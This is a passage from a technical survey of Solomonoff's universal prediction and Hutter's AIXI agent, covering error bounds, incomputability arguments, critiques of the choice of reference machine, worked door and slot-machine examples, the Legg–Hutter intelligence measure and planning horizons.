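The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its bits, so the logarithm on the left is a sum with one term for each bit. As *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) explains, averaging over the sequences that $\mu$ produces turns each term into a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a predicted distribution is from the true one. If the true probability of a 1 is $p$ and the predicted probability is $r$, this divergence is at least $2(p-r)^2$. The total of all the divergences is at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$, so

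$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\big(\mu(1 \mid x_{<t}) - M(1 \mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big] \le \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu),$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for the bits before step $t$. Published versions often add a small constant, because they measure the complexity of $\mu$ slightly differently.

If the source has a complexity of 100 bits, the expected squared errors add up to at most 34.7 over an endless sequence, so the expected number of predictions that are off by 0.1 or more is at most 3,466. The result is stronger for a sequence that follows a fixed rule. Then $\mu(x) = 1$, so the product of the probabilities that $M$ gives to the correct bits never falls below $2^{-100}$. Each time $M$ gives the correct bit a probability below one half, the product more than halves, so this can happen fewer than 100 times.

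Samuel Rathmanner and Marcus Hutter note in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) that the convergence also holds for predictions several steps ahead, and even for predictions about the whole infinite future. An agent needs such predictions to plan ahead.

The bound doesn't determine when the errors will happen. Suppose the sequence has consisted entirely of ones. The program "print a million ones and then a zero" is only a little longer than "print ones forever", because it takes few bits to write a million. A program that stops after 837,461 ones is longer because it has to spell out that number. $M$ therefore gives a zero more probability after a million ones than after 837,461. Hutter's *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes this as occasional poor prediction at steps that are simple to describe. The probability of an error approaches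 zero more slowly than any computable sequence of numbers with a finite sum.

An observer also cannot work out how much error is still to come, because that would require knowing the complexity of the unknown source. Where chance is involved, the predictor learns only the right probabilities, so it will still be wrong about half the time on a fair coin. Solomonoff's bound also left open the possibility that the predictor would make infinitely many wrong guesses where someone who knew $\mu$ would make only finitely many. Hutter ruled this out in 1999 in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* by bounding the difference between the two error counts.

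The source must also be computable. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows a weaker result for a coin whose chance of heads is a number that no program can calculate. The average error of $M$ still goes to zero over time, because the prior contains coins with computable biases arbitrarily close to the true one. This doesn't help with a source whose every bit depends on an incomputable rule.

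### When only some of the bits follow a rule

Many sources are complicated as a whole but have one simple part. In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) imagine a program that learns to tell black-and-white films from colour films. The rule is simple, but any realistic distribution over films is very complex. Solomonoff's bound depends on the complexity of the films and the rule together, so it allows a huge number of errors.

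Hutter had raised a simple version of this problem in 2009. Suppose every even bit repeats the bit before it, as in 00 11 00 00 11, while the odd bits follow no computable pattern. He wrote that a child would soon predict the even bits perfectly, but nobody knew whether Solomonoff's predictor would. Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane later showed that its errors on such bits approach zero. Their proof did not show how fast the errors shrink, and it relied on a result they had received privately. Bauwens and Kuznetsov could find no public version of that result.

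Bauwens and Kuznetsov bound the prediction errors on the bits that a computable pattern determines. If a program of $k$ bits describes the pattern, the squared errors on those bits add up to at most a constant times $k^4 2^{2k}$. For some computable patterns, and for infinitely many strings, the unsquared errors over a string of length $N$ add up to at least the order of $\log N/(\log\log N)^2$, which grows extremely slowly but without limit. On a fully computable sequence, by contrast, the unsquared errors add up to at most about $k \ln 2$.

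The proof uses a game between two players, Alice and Bob, who each keep raising the values of a semimeasure. Alice tries to put weight on bits that the pattern forbids, and Bob responds by putting weight on strings that fit the pattern. Bob has a computable winning strategy. If Alice plays ever better approximations of $M$, Bob's responses add up to a semimeasure that $M$ dominates, with a factor of about $2^{-k}$. $M$ therefore can't give forbidden bits a large share of its weight too often. The exponential in the bound comes from this factor.

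So the predictor does learn Hutter's pattern, but the guarantee is very weak. For a pattern of only 20 bits, $2^{2k}$ is already about a trillion. Bauwens and Kuznetsov don't know whether this exponential is necessary. For classification they prove a much better bound, in which the total squared error grows only polynomially with $k$, provided that the classifier runs within a fixed time limit. Even here, the plain errors can grow without limit for a classifier that always answers 0. But they have a finite total if one replaces $M$ with a related prior that takes the inputs as given and predicts only the answers. (Researchers use the same kind of prior for agents, which don't need to predict their own actions.)

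### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a formal rule for learning from evidence. It applies to every universal predictor. In Sterkenburg's version, no predictor can satisfy both of these conditions:

- Its predictions converge to the correct bits on every computable sequence.
- A program can calculate its predictions.

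For any computable predictor, the proof constructs a sequence that the predictor predicts poorly. At each step, the next bit is one to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable because each bit can be found by running the predictor on the earlier bits.

Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1 the probability $(s+1)/(n+2)$ after $s$ ones in $n$ bits, and it learns the bias of any coin. Suppose each bit of a sequence is the one the rule gives the lower probability, with ties going to 0. The rule starts by giving both bits probability $1/2$, so the first bit is 0. It then gives a 1 the probability $1/3$, so the second bit is 1. Both bits now have probability $1/2$ again, so the third bit is 0, and the rule fails on the simple alternating sequence 010101…. One could add the hypothesis "the bits alternate" to the rule, but the improved rule would fail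 on another sequence built the same way.

An average over all computable measures satisfies the first condition, so it can't satisfy the second. To calculate the average, a program would need a list of exactly those programs that always produce a probability for the next bit. No program can produce such a list, for much the same reason that no program can decide in every case whether another program stops.

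### Why Levin's semimeasures are not enough

Levin's approach doesn't require finding the programs that always produce an answer. It keeps every program on the list, including those that get stuck, and a computer can easily list them all.

A list of functions $f_1, f_2, \dots$ on the whole numbers shows why this helps. If every function has a value everywhere, then $g(i) = f_i(i) + 1$ differs from each of them, so $g$ is not on the list. But if some of the functions may run forever without giving a value, $g$ can be on the list, and it runs forever at its own position. Similarly, the class of semimeasures that a program can approximate from below contains $M$, which dominates every other member, whereas no computable measure dominates all computable measures.

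The difficulty comes back when one uses $M$ to predict. A prediction is the ratio $M(x1)/M(x)$, and a program can approximate both numbers only from below. As the two estimates increase, the estimated ratio can rise or fall, because a larger numerator raises it and a larger denominator lowers it.

Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that no program can approximate the predictions from below, and Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof. If such a program existed, we could use it to build a sequence. We would write ones until the program showed that the predictor gives another 1 a probability above one half. This must happen eventually, because the endless sequence of ones is computable and the predictor converges on it. We would then write a 0 and repeat both steps forever. The resulting sequence is computable, and it contains infinitely many zeros to which the predictor gave a probability below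 one half. This contradicts the predictor's convergence on every computable sequence.

A program can calculate a series of estimates that eventually settles on the right prediction, but it can't confirm that the estimates have settled. Anyone who needs a prediction has to stop the calculation at some point. If a program determines when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and it fails on some simple sequence.

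In a 2009 abstract in *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, Solomonoff wrote that the method's incomputability "in no way inhibits its use for practical prediction". One can approximate the method, and more computing brings the approximation closer, but only the ideal predictor is guaranteed to succeed on every computable sequence.

### The constant between two machines

So far $U$ could be any universal machine, and a different choice changes the length of every program. Sunehag and Hutter show the effect with a box that contains an apple, an orange or a carrot. Treating alternatives as equally likely gives different probabilities depending on how a code divides the objects. If the code first separates vegetables from fruit and then apples from oranges, treating the two options at each step as equally likely gives the carrot a probability of 1/2 and each fruit 1/4. If the code has a separate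 letter for each object, all three get 1/3.

For universal machines, there is a limit to the difference. Let $U$ and $V$ be two of them, and let $c$ be the length of $V$'s interpreter on $U$. Any program for $V$ also works on $U$ if one puts the interpreter in front of it. It follows that

$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c \qquad\text{and}\qquad M_U(x) \ge 2^{-c}\,M_V(x).$$

The same holds in the other direction, with the length of $U$'s interpreter on $V$. The two complexities of a string therefore differ by at most a constant, however long the string is, a result called the invariance theorem. If a predictor's loss is $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to the bits that occurred, the total loss with $U$ exceeds the total loss with $V$ by at most $c$ bits, even on an endless sequence.

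A constant that hardly matters in the long run can determine the next prediction. Suppose $V$ has a 5-bit program for "010101 and then ones" and needs 12 bits to repeat 01 forever. After 010101, the predictor that uses $V$ gives a 0 probability 1/129, while the predictor that uses $U$ gave it 128/129. Here the next bit rules out one of the two programs. But a machine could have a very short program for a particular string of a million bits, and then the predictor might take a million bits to recover. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, notes that a sufficiently poor choice of machine makes the error bound arbitrarily large.

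Sterkenburg points out that the order in which one chooses the machines and the string matters. For two fixed machines, the difference in complexity per bit disappears as the strings get longer, but if one fixes the string first and then chooses the machines, the difference can be anything. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes that prediction succeeds in the long run even with a terrible machine. An agent that acts may not get that far, because a bad prediction can lead it into a trap.

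Nelson Goodman's "grue" puzzle, which is on Hutter's list of open problems, raises the same question in words. All emeralds found before 2020 fit both the hypothesis that emeralds are green and the hypothesis that they are green until 2020 and blue afterwards. The same puzzle arises today with any later year. The first hypothesis looks simpler. But if a language has the word "grue" for "green until 2020 and blue afterwards", and "bleen" for "blue until 2020 and green afterwards", then "all emeralds are grue" is the short description, and defining "green" requires a date. Hutter hoped that someone would identify a class of "natural" universal machines, and he ranked this as the hardest problem on his list.

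Averaging over all universal machines to avoid choosing one replaces the choice of machine with a choice of weights. Young studies such averages for a different purpose. He wants a version of Solomonoff's method that learns from a collection of separate sequences, as language models do, so he gives each possible machine a weight that changes with the data. He proves that these averages form exactly the same class as the ordinary universal priors, which means that each average is itself the universal prior for some particular machine.

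### Is there a universal predictor?

Sterkenburg thinks that Solomonoff's method fails to deliver the universality that its advocates claim for it. He considers two things that universality could mean.

The proof that the predictor succeeds assumes a computable source. This is a very weak assumption about nature, but it means the proof does not cover every way the world could be. Sterkenburg cites the statistician Mark Schervish, who quipped that nature is not, to his knowledge, "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are."

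It could also mean that the predictor does about as well as any method anyone could use. This claim needs no assumption about nature, because the inequality behind dominance holds for every string, even one chosen by an opponent. On any sequence, the total loss of $M$ exceeds that of a given computable predictor by at most the length of that predictor's interpreter. But if the methods people can use are the computable ones, $M$ isn't among them. It does belong to the wider class of all predictors that come from Levin's semimeasures, but Sterkenburg finds this class unnatural, since many of its members are no more usable than $M$. He concludes that Putnam's two conditions exclude each other, and that a method that nearly meets both doesn't count as universal.

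Sterkenburg also disputes the idea that the theory justifies Occam's razor. The theory gives short programs more weight and its predictions provably succeed, but the proof uses only dominance, and one can represent the same class of priors without any reference to program length. Any positive weights on the full list of semimeasures would give an error bound, although its size would depend on the weight of the true source. Hutter had called dominance the central ingredient of the convergence proof, in *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* (2003). Sterkenburg adds that every predictor favours simplicity by some standard, since one can always devise a code in which the sequences it expects have short descriptions.

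He also does not accept Solomonoff's suggestion that the method could at least be a "gold standard" for practical systems to approach. Any computable predictor is an approximation of Solomonoff's method under some choice of universal machine and time limit. The advice to approximate the method therefore rules out no computable predictor unless someone also argues for a particular machine. In his view, that would mean arguing for a particular inductive bias, a preference for some patterns over others before seeing any data.

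Hutter and his colleagues have defended Solomonoff's method in several ways. Sunehag and Hutter derive it from four demands on a predictor's behaviour. The predictor should choose a program to predict with, choose consistently enough that its choices can be described by probabilities, base its initial choice only on the programs' lengths and the rewards at stake, and keep its choice when an observation agrees with the chosen program's prediction. The derivation doesn't settle which machine to use, because the third demand refers to programs on a given machine.

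Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) address the criticism in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. They accept that every learner needs an inductive bias, and illustrate this with a function that maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. Suppose we have seen that it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8, and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that it maps 0 to 0. But $19^{16}$ functions (about 288 quintillion) fit these observations, and equal numbers of them map 0 to each of the 19 possible values. If all functions are equally likely, the three observations provide no information about the value at 0.

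Past experience can't supply the first bias either. Expecting simple guesses to work because they usually have is itself a generalisation from a few observed problems to new ones, so the same counting argument applies to it. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model of evolution. Each creature in an infinite population computes some function from birth, and each day those that give a wrong answer die. After three days, all the survivors are right about 4, 8 and 11. If the original population contained every function equally often, their survival rate on the fourth day is no better than chance. Selection produces creatures that generalise only if the population was already biased towards functions that do.

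Their proposal is to replace simplicity with accessibility. What matters is how short a program is for a predictor that can already use all the information it has, which they call its information vantage point. The text of *Hamlet* takes many bits to write out, but somebody with a library needs only the title. Formally, they give the universal machine an extra tape, $q$, that contains everything available in advance, including any other programming languages. Let $M^q$ be the resulting prior and let $\mu_p$ be the predictor with program $p$. They prove that

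$$L(M^q, x) - L(\mu_p, x) \le I^q(p:x) + \text{constant},$$

where $L$ is the total loss on the sequence $x$, and $I^q(p:x)$ measures how much information $p$ contains about $x$ that isn't already in $q$.

A program that contains next year's sports results could therefore predict them better than $M^q$. But nobody can write that program on purpose this year because, by a second theorem, no short program can create such information. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that $M^q$ may predict badly, but that no realistic alternative would predict much better.

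This answers part of Sterkenburg's criticism. The vantage point depends on what the predictor has access to, so one can't choose it freely to make any method look good. It also explains why a short program deserves more weight without claiming that the world is simple. The constant in the theorem still depends on the reference machine, although Ebtekar and colleagues argue that one can choose the machine so that the constant is small. More importantly, $M^q$ is still uncomputable. The theorem limits how far a usable predictor can outperform $M^q$, but gives no reason to think that one can come close to it. Ebtekar and colleagues do not analyze the trade-off between computing time and data.

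The two sides also interpret the evidence from neural networks differently. In 2025 Chris Mingard and colleagues found that networks with randomly chosen parameters compute simple functions far more often than complex ones. The frequencies roughly followed $2^{-\tilde K}$, where $\tilde K$ is a measure of complexity based on a common compression method. Ebtekar and colleagues count this among the indications that modern systems have a bias like Solomonoff's, though they call such evidence preliminary. Sterkenburg also finds the result interesting, but as a discovery about one particular bias. He would rather ask which kinds of data that bias works or fails on, and he sees no reason to treat one compression method as a stand-in for a universal standard of simplicity.

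## 2000 to 2007: AIXI joins universal prediction to search

Solomonoff's predictor has no influence on the sequence it predicts, and after each prediction it sees the correct answer. An agent that acts has a harder task because its actions change what it observes, and it never finds out what other actions would have led to.

Suppose one slot machine pays 1 on every pull, and a second pays either 2 on every pull or nothing ever. A player who uses only the first machine soon predicts every payment correctly, so the total prediction error stays finite, as Solomonoff's theorem requires. But both hypotheses about the second machine fit this history equally well, so the player's odds between them never change. If the second machine pays 2, the player earns 100 in a hundred pulls but could have earned 200.

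Hutter's *Universal Sequential Decisions in Unknown Environments* defines prediction as "guessing the future, but not influencing it". The distinction between predicting and influencing dates from his 2000 paper *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, which introduced AIXI. Solomonoff's theory covers prediction and classification, where the system's output has no effect on the environment, but not games or optimisation problems such as finding the cheapest way to make a product. In those problems each trial determines what information the agent gets next, and Hutter found that a program fails if it just tries whatever looks cheapest in each cycle.

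Hutter handled the unknown environment by putting Solomonoff's prior inside a planner. He wrote the prior as the Greek letter ξ (xi) and called the agent AIξ, or AIXI.

### From a known environment to an unknown one

Hutter builds the agent in three steps. In the first, the agent knows its deterministic environment $q$, and exhaustive search is enough. The agent chooses the policy $p$ with the largest total reward $V_{1m}^{pq}$ over its lifetime of $m$ cycles.

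In the second step the agent no longer knows which deterministic environment it is in, but it has a correct probability $\mu(q)$ for each. It now chooses the policy with the best average,

$$V_{1m}^{p\mu} = \sum_q \mu(q)\, V_{1m}^{pq}.$$

Once the agent has a history, many environments drop out, because they would have responded differently to the same actions. The agent averages over those that remain and divides by their total probability:

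$$V_{km}^{p\mu} = \frac{\sum_{q \text{ fits the history}} \mu(q)\, V_{km}^{pq}}{\sum_{q \text{ fits the history}} \mu(q)}.$$

The third step deals with the case where nobody knows $\mu$. Every program that reads actions and prints observations and rewards counts as a possible environment, and the agent replaces $\mu(q)$ with $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is the length of the program in bits. Hutter remarks that the definition "could not be easier". In cycle $k$ the agent takes the action

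$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\; \max_{p}\; \sum_{q} 2^{-\ell(q)}\, V_{km}^{pq}.$$

Here $p$ ranges over the policies that would have taken the agent's past actions and would now take $a_k$, and $q$ ranges over the programs that fit the history. The formula drops the denominator because it is the same for every policy and so can't affect which one is best.

This version compares whole policies. Hutter proves that the agent takes the same actions if it uses expectimax, the search that alternates maximising over actions with averaging over responses. To do that, it needs a probability for each sequence of responses to a given sequence of actions, and it gets one by adding up the weights of all the programs that respond in that way. Written out in full, AIXI's choice is

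$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[\,r_k+\dots+r_m\,]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\dots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\dots o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) warns that nobody should expect to grasp the model's full meaning from one line.

### Reading the formula

The rightmost sum includes every program $q$ that makes the universal machine $U$ print exactly the observations and rewards $o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m$ when given the actions $a_1 \dots a_m$. The program must print each response before it reads the next action, so an environment can't react to actions the agent hasn't taken yet. Each program contributes $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so the sum is the total prior weight of the environments that would respond to these actions in this way.

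The actions and responses up to cycle $k-1$ have already happened, so they are the same in every branch of the calculation. The sums therefore exclude any program that would have responded differently to those actions. AIXI needs no other learning mechanism, because each new observation removes the programs that fail to output it and the rest keep their relative weights.

The square bracket contains the total reward from the present cycle to the last one that the agent counts. It omits earlier rewards because no action can change them now. The alternating sums and maxima of expectimax are to the left of the bracket, in the order the agent will see responses and choose actions. The leftmost $\arg\max$ picks the action. AIXI takes it, receives the actual response, and repeats the calculation with the longer history.

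The programs are deterministic, but the formula also handles chance. A program for a world with coin tosses must contain their results, at one bit per toss. For every program in which the next toss is heads, there is an equally long one in which it is tails, so the two outcomes get equal weight. In his shorter paper, Hutter writes the prior as a weighted average of probabilistic environments, where an environment $\mu$ has a weight of about $2^{-K(\mu)}$. If the environment is computable, the predictions converge to the true probabilities for the actions the agent actually takes, as with Solomonoff's predictor.

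The prior assigns probabilities to the environment's responses, given the agent's actions. Hutter mentions an alternative he could not rule out, in which the prior also assigns probabilities to the agent's actions and the agent conditions on them afterwards.

Because the programs print rewards as well as observations, a hypothesis about the environment is also a hypothesis about the goal, so AIXI does not have to be told its goal. If it is rewarded only for winning at chess, it must learn from its history both how the pieces move and that winning brings reward. Hutter shows that an agent will play by minimax if it knows its opponent is perfect. AIXI has to learn what kind of opponent it faces, so it could also exploit one who always makes the same mistake.

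Hutter credits the ideas behind AIXI to seven people. Epicurus taught that one should keep every hypothesis that fits the facts, and Ockham preferred simple ones. Bayes contributed a way to update beliefs, Turing the abstract computing machine, Kolmogorov the measure of complexity, Solomonoff the prior, and Bellman the planning method. Like Solomonoff's theory, AIXI assumes only that some program can compute the probabilities of what the agent will observe.

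Hutter calls the model parameter-free, but somebody still has to choose the universal machine, the sets of possible actions and observations, and the horizon. Nor can any computer run AIXI, because no program can find out in every case which programs print a given history. (Hutter also designed a computable version, AIXI*tl*, which limits the length and running time of programs.)

### Three openings and a prize that stays put

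For example, suppose a prize is always behind the same one of two doors. The agent opens one door in each of three cycles and receives a reward of 1 each time it finds the prize. Suppose also that only two programs matter. "The prize is on the left" is 3 bits long, and "the prize is on the right" is 4. Their weights are $2^{-3} = 1/8$ and $2^{-4} = 1/16$, which normalize to probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3.

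If AIXI opens the left door and finds the prize, only the 3-bit program remains. The agent opens left twice more and earns 3 in total. If it finds nothing, only the 4-bit program remains, so it switches to the right and earns 2. The formula multiplies each total by the weight of the program behind it:

$$3 \times \tfrac18 + 2 \times \tfrac1{16} = \tfrac12.$$

Opening the right door first gives $3 \times \tfrac1{16} + 2 \times \tfrac18 = \tfrac7{16}$, which is less than the $\tfrac12$ for the left door, so AIXI opens the left door. Dividing both numbers by the total weight of $\tfrac3{16}$ gives the expected rewards, $\tfrac83$ for the left door and $\tfrac73$ for the right.

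| Plan | Reward if prize is left | Reward if prize is right | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open left, switch after a failure | 3 | 2 | 8/3 |
| Open right, switch after a failure | 2 | 3 | 7/3 |
| Left, left, left | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Left, left, right | 2 | 1 | 5/3 |
| Right, right, right | 0 | 3 | 1 |

With a fixed action chain, every opening of the left door is worth 2/3 and every opening of the right door 1/3, so no chain can beat three left openings, which earn 2. AIXI's policy earns 2/3 more because after one failure the agent knows where the prize is and can use that knowledge twice.

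On a different universal machine the lengths might be reversed, and AIXI would then open the right door first, with equally good reason. In this example a bad choice of machine wastes at most one opening, since the agent can correct its mistake.

### Keeping only the shortest model

The sum over all programs is the most expensive part of AIXI. Potapov and Rodionov consider what happens if the agent keeps only the best one. In each cycle, it finds the shortest program $q^*$ that fits the history and plans as if that program were the true environment:

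$$q^* = \arg\min_{q \text{ fits the history}} \ell(q), \qquad a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\;\max_{a_{k+1}\dots a_m} V_{km}^{q^*}(a_k \dots a_m).$$

The second formula searches for the best chain of actions, without averages or policies. The planner treats a single deterministic program as a known deterministic environment, where the best chain is as good as the best policy. Potapov and Rodionov thus return to the first model of intelligence, with a best guess in place of a known world. The search is still exhaustive, and they think it takes too much computation to carry out as it stands.

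With three openings, the simplification does not reduce the agent's expected reward. The shortest program puts the prize on the left, so the agent plans to open left three times. If the first opening fails, that program no longer fits the history, so the agent chooses the 4-bit program and opens right twice. Its expected reward is 8/3, the same as AIXI's, although it never considered that it might have to switch.

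The difference appears when gathering information reduces the reward. Suppose the agent may open only one door, but can first look through the keyhole, which subtracts 0.1 from its reward. Under the mixture of both programs, opening the left door at once has an expected reward of 2/3. Looking first and then opening the correct door gives 0.9 in either case, so AIXI looks first.

The agent with a single model assigns probability 1 to the prize being on the left. It calculates a reward of 1 for opening the left door immediately and 0.9 for looking first and then opening it, so it opens the door without looking. If the true odds are 2 to 1 in favor of the left door, its expected reward is only 2/3, about 0.23 less than AIXI's.

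Looking is worth something only if what the agent sees could change what it does next. If looking uses up no reward, its value is the best policy's expected reward minus the best chain's. With odds of 2 to 1, this is $1 - 2/3 = 1/3$, so AIXI would give up as much as 1/3 in reward to look. If the agent is certain what it will see, it can fix its response in advance, so the best chain earns as much as the best policy. An agent with one certain model will therefore not give up any reward for information, whatever is at stake. It can still learn, but only from observations it gets while doing something else.

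How much this matters depends on how close the competing programs are in length. If "right" took 7 bits, the odds would be 16 to 1 and the chance of an error about 6 per cent. That is too low to justify giving up 0.1 to look, so both agents would open left. With a difference of three bits, the chance of an error is 1 in 9, so AIXI looks. The shortest program often has most of the weight once the agent has a long history. Early on, or when nothing in the history bears on an important question, several programs may have similar weights.

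The two slot machines are an example in which the loss keeps growing. Suppose the program for "the second machine never pays" is 3 bits long and the program for "it always pays 2" is 4 bits long. An agent that keeps only the shorter program pulls the first machine forever, because the payments of 1 never contradict its model, and it earns 100 in a hundred pulls. An agent that keeps both programs and tries the second machine first has a 1/3 chance of earning 200 and a 2/3 chance of earning 99, for an expected total of about 132.7.

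An agent that uses a single model also misjudges chance. A program that fits a history of coin tosses predicts one definite result for the next toss, and the agent treats that result as certain. If the program predicts heads, the agent will pay 0.8 for a bet that returns 1 on heads, expecting to gain 0.2. With a fair coin, it loses 0.3 on average. Potapov and Rodionov suggest dividing a model into a regular part and noise, but their aim is to simplify the search for models. They don't claim that their agent performs as well as AIXI. They use a single model for simplicity, and they call the principle of choosing the shortest description of the data a "rough approximation" of Solomonoff's probabilities.

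### In what sense AIXI is optimal

AIXI has the highest expected reward of any policy, averaged over all computable environments and weighted by the universal prior. This follows from its definition as the policy that maximizes that expectation. *From AGI to ASI*, whose writers include Hutter, calls this the precise sense in which AIXI is optimal and adds that AIXI does not achieve the highest reward in every environment. In the example with the doors, an agent that opens the right-hand door first earns 3 when the prize is on the right, while AIXI earns 2.

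AIXI is optimal by the standard of its own prior, but the same could be said of any agent judged by its own beliefs, even one that was sure the prize was on the right. The claim for AIXI has more content only to the extent that its prior is reasonable, so the claim depends on the same arguments about simplicity and universal machines as Solomonoff's predictor.

Hutter points out that statisticians accept this kind of optimality elsewhere, such as in the bandit problem. They assume a prior over each machine's payment rate, calculate the policy with the highest expected total, and widely regard that policy as optimal. If AIXI is judged by the same standard, theorems that compare it with an agent that knows the true environment measure how much reward it loses by not knowing that environment, not whether it is optimal.

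Hutter called an agent universal if it can solve every solvable problem and learn every learnable task without prior knowledge of the environment, and universally optimal if no program can do so in significantly fewer cycles. His main claim was that he expected AIXI to be universally optimal. He argued by analogy with prediction. AIXI's predictions converge to the true probabilities, and an agent that plans with the true probabilities is optimal, so AIXI's actions might converge to optimal ones.

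Hutter himself identified the weak point in this argument. To choose the best action, an agent needs good predictions for all its possible actions, but the convergence theorem covers only the actions it takes. He called an environment uniform if predictions for untaken actions improve along with those for taken ones. He showed that in such environments AIXI's wrong decisions become rare, if one weights them by how much reward they lose and limits the horizon, but he admitted that some relevant environments are not uniform. The two slot machines are not uniform as long as the player stays with the first. Hutter and others later found that the stronger claims fail in general.

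Actions make even pure prediction harder to analyse. Suppose the agent's action is a guess at the next bit of a sequence, and it receives a reward of 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. If it guesses 0 and gets no reward, the bit must have been 1. AIXI cannot infer this at first, because its prior includes programs that would reward neither guess.

Hutter proved only that the number of errors is at most a constant times $2^K$, where $K$ is the complexity of the sequence. For a sequence with a 20-bit program, this bound is about a million times the constant, while Solomonoff's predictor makes fewer than 20 errors, if an error means giving the correct bit a probability below one half. Each of the predictor's errors removes at least half of the remaining weight, but Hutter's proof guarantees only that each of AIXI's errors removes one program. The proof also assumes that the agent counts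 only the next reward. He suspected that the true number of errors is proportional to $K$, partly because he couldn't construct a sequence on which AIXI does worse.

Pareto optimality is a weaker property that is easier to prove. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI is Pareto optimal because it maximizes the weighted average over environments, and any such policy would have a higher average. In the example with the doors, Pareto optimality rules out always opening the left door, because switching after a failure does just as well if the prize is on the left and better if it is on the right. But it doesn't rule out opening the right door first. Hutter treats Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for optimality.

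### The Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence

If AIXI is the best agent by some standard, the same standard can also rank other agents. Hutter developed this idea with Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) begin by summarising psychologists' definitions of intelligence in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

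They then make each part of the sentence precise. The environments are all the computable ones in which the total reward is at most 1. An agent achieves its goals in environment $\mu$ to the extent that its expected total reward $V_\mu^\pi$ is high, where $\pi$ is the agent's policy. Since there are infinitely many environments, equal weights are impossible, and Legg and Hutter again use simplicity. The intelligence of an agent is

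$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_\mu 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi.$$

They base their case for these weights on intelligence tests. An intelligent person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10. The polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for $k = 1$ to 4, but its next value is 58. Like a test that counts 10 as correct, the measure rewards a preference for simple patterns.

Suppose the two environments with doors were the only ones and each successful opening gave a reward of 1/3. AIXI would score $\tfrac18 \times 1 + \tfrac1{16} \times \tfrac23 = \tfrac16$. An agent that always opened the left door would score 1/8, and one that always opened the right door would score 1/16.

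Legg and Hutter compare some simple agents over the full range of environments. An agent that acts at random scores low because it fails to exploit even the simplest pattern. IBM's Deep Blue also scores very low. It would do very well in the chess environment, but that environment has a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well after each observation does better than chance in almost every environment. It follows the table nine times in ten and otherwise experiments. A version that remembers the last two steps does better still. The comparison soon becomes too difficult for more complicated agents, and Legg and Hutter say that experiments would be needed to know how well a human would do in complex environments.

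AIXI has the highest possible score, but this is not independent evidence in its favour, because $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the expected reward of $\pi$ under the universal prior, the same quantity that AIXI maximises. The measure's contribution is an argument that this quantity should be called intelligence. AIXI's score is a reason to think that it is the upper limit of machine intelligence only for someone who accepts this argument.

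Several objections concern the weights. Changing the universal machine can reverse the order of two agents, as Legg and Hutter acknowledge. They expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the machine is simple, but possibly large for agents less complex than the machine. *From AGI to ASI* also suggests that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong standard for systems meant to be useful in ours. One could choose a machine on which environments like ours have short programs, but the measure would then contain an assumption about the world, which its designers had tried to avoid.

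The measure also can't be calculated, because $K$ can't. Legg and Hutter suggest replacing $K$ with a measure of complexity that counts a program's running time as well as its length, arguing that a short program that runs for an enormous time isn't really simple. This would limit the computation needed to simulate the environments, but not the computation the agent uses, because the definition deliberately ignores the agent's inner workings. Two agents that choose the same actions get the same score, even if one takes a second per choice and the other takes a billion years.

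### How far ahead to plan

In the formula, AIXI plans only up to cycle $m$, and the choice of $m$ affects its behaviour from the start. As in the bandit problem, exploring is worth more when more steps remain. With odds of 2 to 1 that the second slot machine never pays, AIXI stays with the first machine if it has one pull left, but tries the second if it has three or more. AIXI explores when it expects the information to gain it more reward by cycle $m$ than it loses by exploring, and stops when it is sure enough about its environment.

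If the agent's lifetime is known, $m$ can be the last cycle. Hutter notes that the lifetime is usually unknown, since how long people run an agent may depend on how well it does. A constant discount factor removes the fixed end, but someone has to choose the factor, which determines the effective horizon.

The horizon can grow with the agent's age, which avoids a fixed time scale. If the reward in cycle $k$ has weight $1/k^2$, a reward in cycle $2k$ always counts a quarter as much as one in cycle $k$. Hutter finds this appealing because people aged $k$ years seldom plan more than about the next $k$ years. But he prefers a weight of $2^{-K(k)}$, which makes the effective horizon grow faster than any computable function. Oddly, a reward in cycle 1,000,000 then counts for more than one in cycle 837,461, because the first number has a shorter description.

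A moving horizon can also make an agent change its plans without learning anything new. Suppose an agent always counts only the next two rewards, and knows it can take either a reward of 1 in cycle 2 or a reward of 3 in cycle 3. In cycle 1 it counts only cycles 1 and 2, so it plans to take the 1. In cycle 2 it counts cycles 2 and 3, so it waits for the larger reward. This can't happen with a fixed end $m$, because the best plan at the start remains the best plan later.

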